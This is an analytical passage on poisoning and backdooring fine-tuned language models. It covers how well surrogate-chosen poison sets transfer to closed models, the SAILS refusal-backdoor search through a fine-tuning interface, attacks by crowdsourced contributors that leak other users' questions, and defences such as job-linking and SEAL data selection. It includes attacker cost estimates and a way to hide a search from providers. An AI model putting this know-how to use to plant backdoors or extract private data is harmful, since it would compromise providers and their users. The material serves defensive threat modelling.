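The last two runs are the most informative, but only the provider can carry them out or authorize them. The simpler runs also need its permission, because measuring the result means sending harmful requests to a live service. Fraser and colleagues recommend that systematic safety research compare open models, where the interventions are known. That makes sense for studying how fine-tuning affects safety, but it can't show how much protection a particular closed service provides. A provider could run the on-and-off comparison itself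 and publish the attack success rates without revealing its filters or thresholds.

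## What does limited transfer mean for threat models of closed systems?

A threat model sets out what an attacker wants, knows and can do. For attacks on fine-tuning services, it matters a lot whether the attacker can test the trained model and try again. An attacker who can do this can discard data that fails to transfer, while one who can't needs the data to transfer on the first attempt.

| Attacker | Feedback from the target | Need for a surrogate | Cost of a failed transfer |
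|---|---|---|---|
| Customer with many jobs | Full tests after every job | None, though it can save jobs | One fee, and one more job for the provider to notice |
| Customer with one job | One test, too late to change the data | Only for benign-looking data that a score has to find | The whole attempt |
| Contributor to someone else's data | At most the deployed model's answers | Useful for rehearsal | The contributed data, often with no second chance |
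| Someone who plants public data | Usually none | Useful for rehearsal, preferably on several models | Little, if many people train on the data |

### Customers with one job or many

Suppose that one in five data sets chosen on a surrogate works on the closed model (an invented figure). A customer with one job has a 20% chance of success. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one of n jobs succeeds is

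1 − (1 − 0.2)ⁿ

which is 89% for ten jobs. Sets chosen on the same surrogate may well fail together, so the real chance could be lower. Still, a customer who can run ten jobs doesn't need reliable transfer.

Attackers may not need a surrogate model. In the full-size backdoor tests by Muhamed and colleagues, a random poison set had an average attack success rate of 28% across the three settings. The best of ten random sets averaged 34%, and the best of 120 averaged 52%. These gains came only from trying more random sets, without gradients or a learned scorer.

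A customer who can run only one fine-tuning job depends on the average result. If they only want a model that complies with harmful requests, openly harmful or handwritten examples have worked on closed models without a surrogate model. A surrogate becomes important when the provider's screening would catch such examples. Benign-looking data selected using one developer's model kept only about a quarter of its advantage on another's, so a single attempt would be risky. The fee for a small job is trivial, but the customer could lose the account if the provider closes it.

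### A search through a fine-tuning interface

Muhamed and colleagues also ran SAILS, their method for learning which poison sets work, on a model they could reach only through the interface of Tinker, a fine-tuning service from Thinking Machines Lab. The model, Kimi-K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active at a time.

The goal was again the refusal backdoor, set off by a trigger phrase. Each training set had 200 clean pairs and two poisoned examples from a pool of 900. The researchers first measured 100 random poison sets. Then, in each of five rounds, they used the scorer to rate 500,000 candidate sets and tested the top 20.

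With 200 oracle queries, SAILS reached an ASR of 72%. The best of 200 random sets reached 46%, and the random mean was 16%.

The 72% is probably a little too high. It is the best test result among ten final sets, and results on this service varied by about 7 points between seeds. If the results of ten equally good sets had a standard deviation of 7 points, the highest would on average be about 11 points above their true rate. The best random set may also have been lucky, so most of the 26-point lead is probably real. But this was one backdoor on one model, and the search was fairly small. A pool of 900 contains only 404,550 pairs, so the scorer could rate most of them.

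Kimi-K2.5 also has open weights, which the researchers chose not to use, so this was not a test of a safeguarded proprietary service. They don't report having to pass any data screening or safety evaluation, and a filter for harmful content would be unlikely to flag a polite refusal. They could also measure the loss on a fixed response, which requires token probabilities that some closed services don't provide. The experiment shows that an attacker can search effectively without seeing any weights, but it is unknown how far the search would get against a provider that checks files and finished models.

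Cost is unlikely to prevent the attack. At the price per example that Fraser and colleagues paid to train GPT-4o-mini, 200 runs of this size would cost roughly $100. Each run took about ten minutes, or about 33 hours for 200 runs.

### What repeated jobs reveal to a provider

A provider could notice a search like this by comparing fine-tuning jobs, even if every file and every model looked harmless by itself. In the Kimi experiment, any two training files shared at least 200 of their 202 examples, and the finished models received the same test prompts, all containing the same phrase.

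Honest customers also submit near-identical files, for instance when they compare two versions of a data set, so similarity alone justifies a closer audit but not a ban. But it would be odd for an honest customer to swap the same two examples 200 times and test each result with the same unusual phrase.

Research on linking such evidence has so far dealt with prompts. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes "stateful" defenses, which use a user's history under a stable account, and acknowledges that attackers may switch accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a monitor that groups related requests from different accounts. With 100 times as much background traffic, it detected 65.8% of misuse at a false-positive rate of 1.47%, compared with 55% for the best standard monitor. The grouping approach helps only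 when an attack leaves enough repeated, related evidence. A trial-and-error search requires repeated attempts, so it might be easier to catch than many other attacks, but neither paper tests fine-tuning jobs.

For a repeat customer, a surrogate may therefore help mainly by hiding part of the search from the provider. In one test by Muhamed and colleagues, a scorer trained on about 1,500 small runs needed ten full-size runs to find a strong set. Both kinds of run used the same base model, and the researchers didn't test whether a scorer trained on one model can rank sets for another. If it can, a provider might see ten suspicious jobs instead of 200.

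Providers can also limit the information each fine-tuning job gives the customer. In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues describe an attack that used the loss values returned by a fine-tuning interface to improve prompt injections (instructions hidden in text that a model reads). The same values could inform a search for training data. Reporting them less precisely would slow an attacker down, but it would also make it harder for honest customers to diagnose a bad run.

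### Contributors who get no second try

Companies often build training sets from conversations and examples that users supply. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, asked whether one contributor could make the resulting model reveal questions that other contributors had submitted. Their attacker knows the subject area but not the base model. Once the company deploys the fine-tuned model, the attacker can prompt it and read its answers but cannot see its probabilities or weights.

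The researchers planned the attack on a small surrogate, Gemma-3-4B, using public data from a related field. They then tried it on four other open models, adding 100 poisoned examples to 5,040 ordinary ones. The table gives the percentage of other people's questions that each model reproduced almost word for word.

| Target | Math, clean | Math, poisoned | Math and code, clean | Math and code, poisoned |
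|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.84% | 6.48% | 1.19% | 1.28% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.38% | 8.44% | 1.84% | 2.59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.31% | 2.77% | 1.90% | 6.07% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1.85% | 4.47% | 1.21% | 5.53% |

The poison increased leakage in all eight cases and more than doubled it in five. The size of the increase varied with both the model and the data, and no model was consistently resistant. The Qwen models leaked much more on the math data and only slightly more on the mixed data, while Llama did the opposite. On a third data set, Finance Alpaca, a variant of the attack raised the leakage rate for Llama and Mistral but lowered it for both Qwen models, from 2.22% to 1.84% and from 2.04% to 1.24%. A contributor who doesn't know the base model can't predict the result.

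The surrogate also may not have contributed much. Furukawa and Oprea used it to settle one design choice, and the six options they tried gave rates between 1.15% and 1.36% on the surrogate. They also used it to decide how to allocate their later queries, which raised the rate from 5.93% to 6.48% for Qwen2.5-7B on the math data. Most of the effect seems to come from the general design of the poison, which would probably have worked nearly as well without a surrogate.

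Partial success is more useful to this attacker than to someone installing a backdoor. On the mixed data, Qwen2.5-14B leaked about 130 questions instead of 93. The attack is weak, but the contributor still gets the extra questions, whereas a backdoor that works 3% of the time may be useless.

Filtering the contributions did not help much. The best detector found 39% of the poisoned examples, and 63% of the examples it flagged were clean. A language model used as a judge found only 4%. Computing the training loss only on answers, not questions, worked better. It cut the rate for the poisoned Qwen2.5-7B on math from 6.48% to 1.70%, compared with 1.19% for clean data. A company can make that change without knowing whether there is an attacker.

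*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) considers a similar contributor, who supplies a few samples, has no access to the training program or the weights, and later prompts the deployed model to extract private records. It also studies an attacker with access to the training process, but says this may be unrealistic outside federated learning, in which several parties train a model together.

Someone who plants data in public has even less information and doesn't know whether anyone will use the data. Souly and colleagues point out that developers train on large collections of public web data, and that attackers could also infiltrate the contractors who write fine-tuning data.

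Unreliable transfer matters less when there are many victims. If 1,000 companies train on a planted data set and the attack works on 5% of their models (again, invented figures), the attacker has compromised 50 models. An attacker who wants one particular company's model has only a 5% chance of success. Testing the attack on several model families makes sense in both cases, because the attacker can't know which family a victim will choose.

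### Does poor transfer protect closed models?

Muhamed and colleagues argue that if sets chosen on one model fail on others, the attacker needs access to each target, which substantially limits the scope of the attack. This is true of contributors and planters, and of one-job customers who need their data to look benign. Hidden weights and an unfamiliar architecture are real obstacles for these attackers.

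Limited transfer doesn't protect a service from repeat customers, who already have the access that attackers are assumed to lack. It also doesn't protect against attack data that doesn't depend on a surrogate model. For example, openly harmful examples work on almost any model, and a closed model can generate number lists that pass a hidden trait to a fresh copy of itself.

The evidence of poor transfer also comes from fairly weak attempts. Muhamed and colleagues optimized their backdoor sets for LLaMA-3-8B alone and then tested them on other models. Sets designed to work on several models might transfer better, as mixed surrogates did in the image experiments.

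A provider has little control over the protection it gets from limited transfer. That protection depends on how closely the closed model resembles the open models available to attackers, which can change with any new release. If a company published an open model built on the same base as its closed one, attackers would have a much better surrogate. A provider can reasonably treat poor transfer as making some attacks less likely, but it would be unwise to relax account limits or audits because of it.

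### Surrogates for defenders

The same tools can find risky data before an honest customer trains on it. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, learn a weight wᵢ for each fine-tuning example by solving two nested problems:

w* = arg min L_safe(θ*(w)), where θ*(w) = arg min Σ wᵢ ℓ(zᵢ; θ)

Here ℓ(zᵢ; θ) is the loss on example i, θ*(w) denotes the parameters of a model trained on the weighted examples, and L_safe is that model's loss on a trusted set of safe answers. The MetaPoison attack solves much the same problem for images, with the goal reversed. The full method compares a model that fits both the safe answers and the fine-tuning data with one that fits only the fine-tuning data. If an example has a higher loss on the first model, it conflicts with safety, and the method lowers its weight. The defender then keeps only the top-ranked examples.

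Shen and colleagues trained this selector on one of two small models, Phi-3-Mini or Pythia-2.8B, then used the data it selected to fine-tune a larger model, Merlinite-7B. The full dataset combined 90,000 ordinary examples with 22,000 potentially unsafe ones. GPT-4 compared the resulting model's answers with those of a model trained on the full dataset. The table shows the gain in win rate on two safety tests, in percentage points.

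| Data kept | Selector trained on Phi-3 | Selector trained on Pythia | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 19.1 | 15.7 | 5.0 |
| 20% | 14.2 | 14.5 | 15.2 |

When the researchers kept 80% of the data, both selectors clearly beat random selection, which is good evidence that a defender's ranking can transfer to another model. At 20%, the selectors were no safer than random selection, perhaps because training on so little data did less damage. The paper's main result for Merlinite matches the Phi-3 row to the decimal, so it seems no selector was trained on Merlinite itself, and we can't tell how much was lost in transfer.

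The unsafe examples came from a red-teaming collection, so they were much easier to recognize than the benign-looking data that attackers select. In a separate experiment, Shen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 90% of a benign dataset. Their selection method had a win rate of 52.0% on one safety test, compared with 50.2% for random selection, but random selection did slightly better on the other, at 53.5% compared with 52.6%.

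Defenders do have one advantage, since they can discard many harmless examples to remove the dangerous ones. Suppose the risk scores on a surrogate and a target both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.5. If an attacker selects the surrogate's top 1%, only about 13% of those examples will be in the target's top 1%. If a defender discards the surrogate's top 20%, that removes about 71% of the target's top 1%. The same mediocre surrogate is therefore much more useful for cleaning a large data set than for finding its most dangerous examples.

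Screening data with a surrogate model works only if most of the data is fine. If a malicious customer uploads 100 examples chosen for an attack, discarding the worst fifth still leaves 80. Screening is better suited to honest customers and to the maintainers of public data sets, who can't compute scores on a closed model. Shen and colleagues also suggest that providers of closed fine-tuning services could use their method. A provider has the target model's weights, so a smaller surrogate would mainly save it computing time.

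A defender can also trust one surrogate too much. The July 2026 paper on *DataShield* warns that a sample rated low-risk on one model may still weaken another, so it estimates risk with several source models.

### Average and worst-case transfer

The shopping-agent experiment by Muhamed and colleagues shows that an average can be misleading. Across the 750 random pairs of poisoned examples, the mean attack success rate was 8.5% and the median was 0%, but 5% of the pairs reached about 66% or more.

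An attacker who runs one job with a random pair would expect 8.5%. One who could run 45 jobs would have a 90% chance of finding at least one pair in the top 5%, since 1 − 0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 0.90. The best random pair reached 84%, but SAILS found one that reached 91%, so random sampling missed the worst case. A provider can use the average to estimate what a careless or unlucky attacker would achieve, and the upper end of the distribution to estimate what a persistent one can achieve.

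Averaging over models hides just as much. Across nine new models, SAILS had an average advantage in loss of only 0.02 for the command backdoor, but the choice of set mattered much more on Mistral-7B than this average suggests. One random set brought that model's loss down to 0.006, meaning that it produced the attacker's command with near certainty when the trigger was present. The best SAILS set had a loss of 0.438. If Mistral's developer had tested only the sets chosen on a surrogate, it would have missed the most dangerous set in the experiment.

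The average over models is a sensible measure for someone who plants public data and doesn't care whose model it affects. A provider needs to know the risk for each of the few models it offers, and it can test those models directly rather than infer the risk from open ones.

For each model, the provider could measure the effect of three kinds of data: many random sets, sets chosen on several open surrogates, and the strongest sets it can find using the model's own gradients and repeated runs. The gap between the last two is the protection the provider currently gets from poor transfer. The strongest sets show how large the effect could become if an attacker found a better surrogate or ran enough jobs.

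The results should also state how many jobs the attacker is allowed. Muhamed and colleagues argue that claims about vulnerability mean little without this number. A provider that allows ten jobs before a review should know the success rate after ten jobs, both with and without its other safeguards. The published SAILS results don't include the rate with safeguards, since the researchers didn't test their sets against active defenses or try to make them hard to detect.

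Measuring refusal rates alone would miss some of the attacks. *PoisonForge* (2026) considers an attacker who wants the model to include chosen content, such as a brand name, in its answers to one kind of task and behave normally elsewhere. A provider would have to test separately for that and for leaks of other contributors' data.

Testing on small stand-in models takes less compute, but the results may not hold for large models. Wang and colleagues, in their work on small training runs, note that relatively few studies have examined when such results do hold. A provider could use a small model to narrow thousands of candidate sets to a shortlist, but it should run the final tests on the model it sells.
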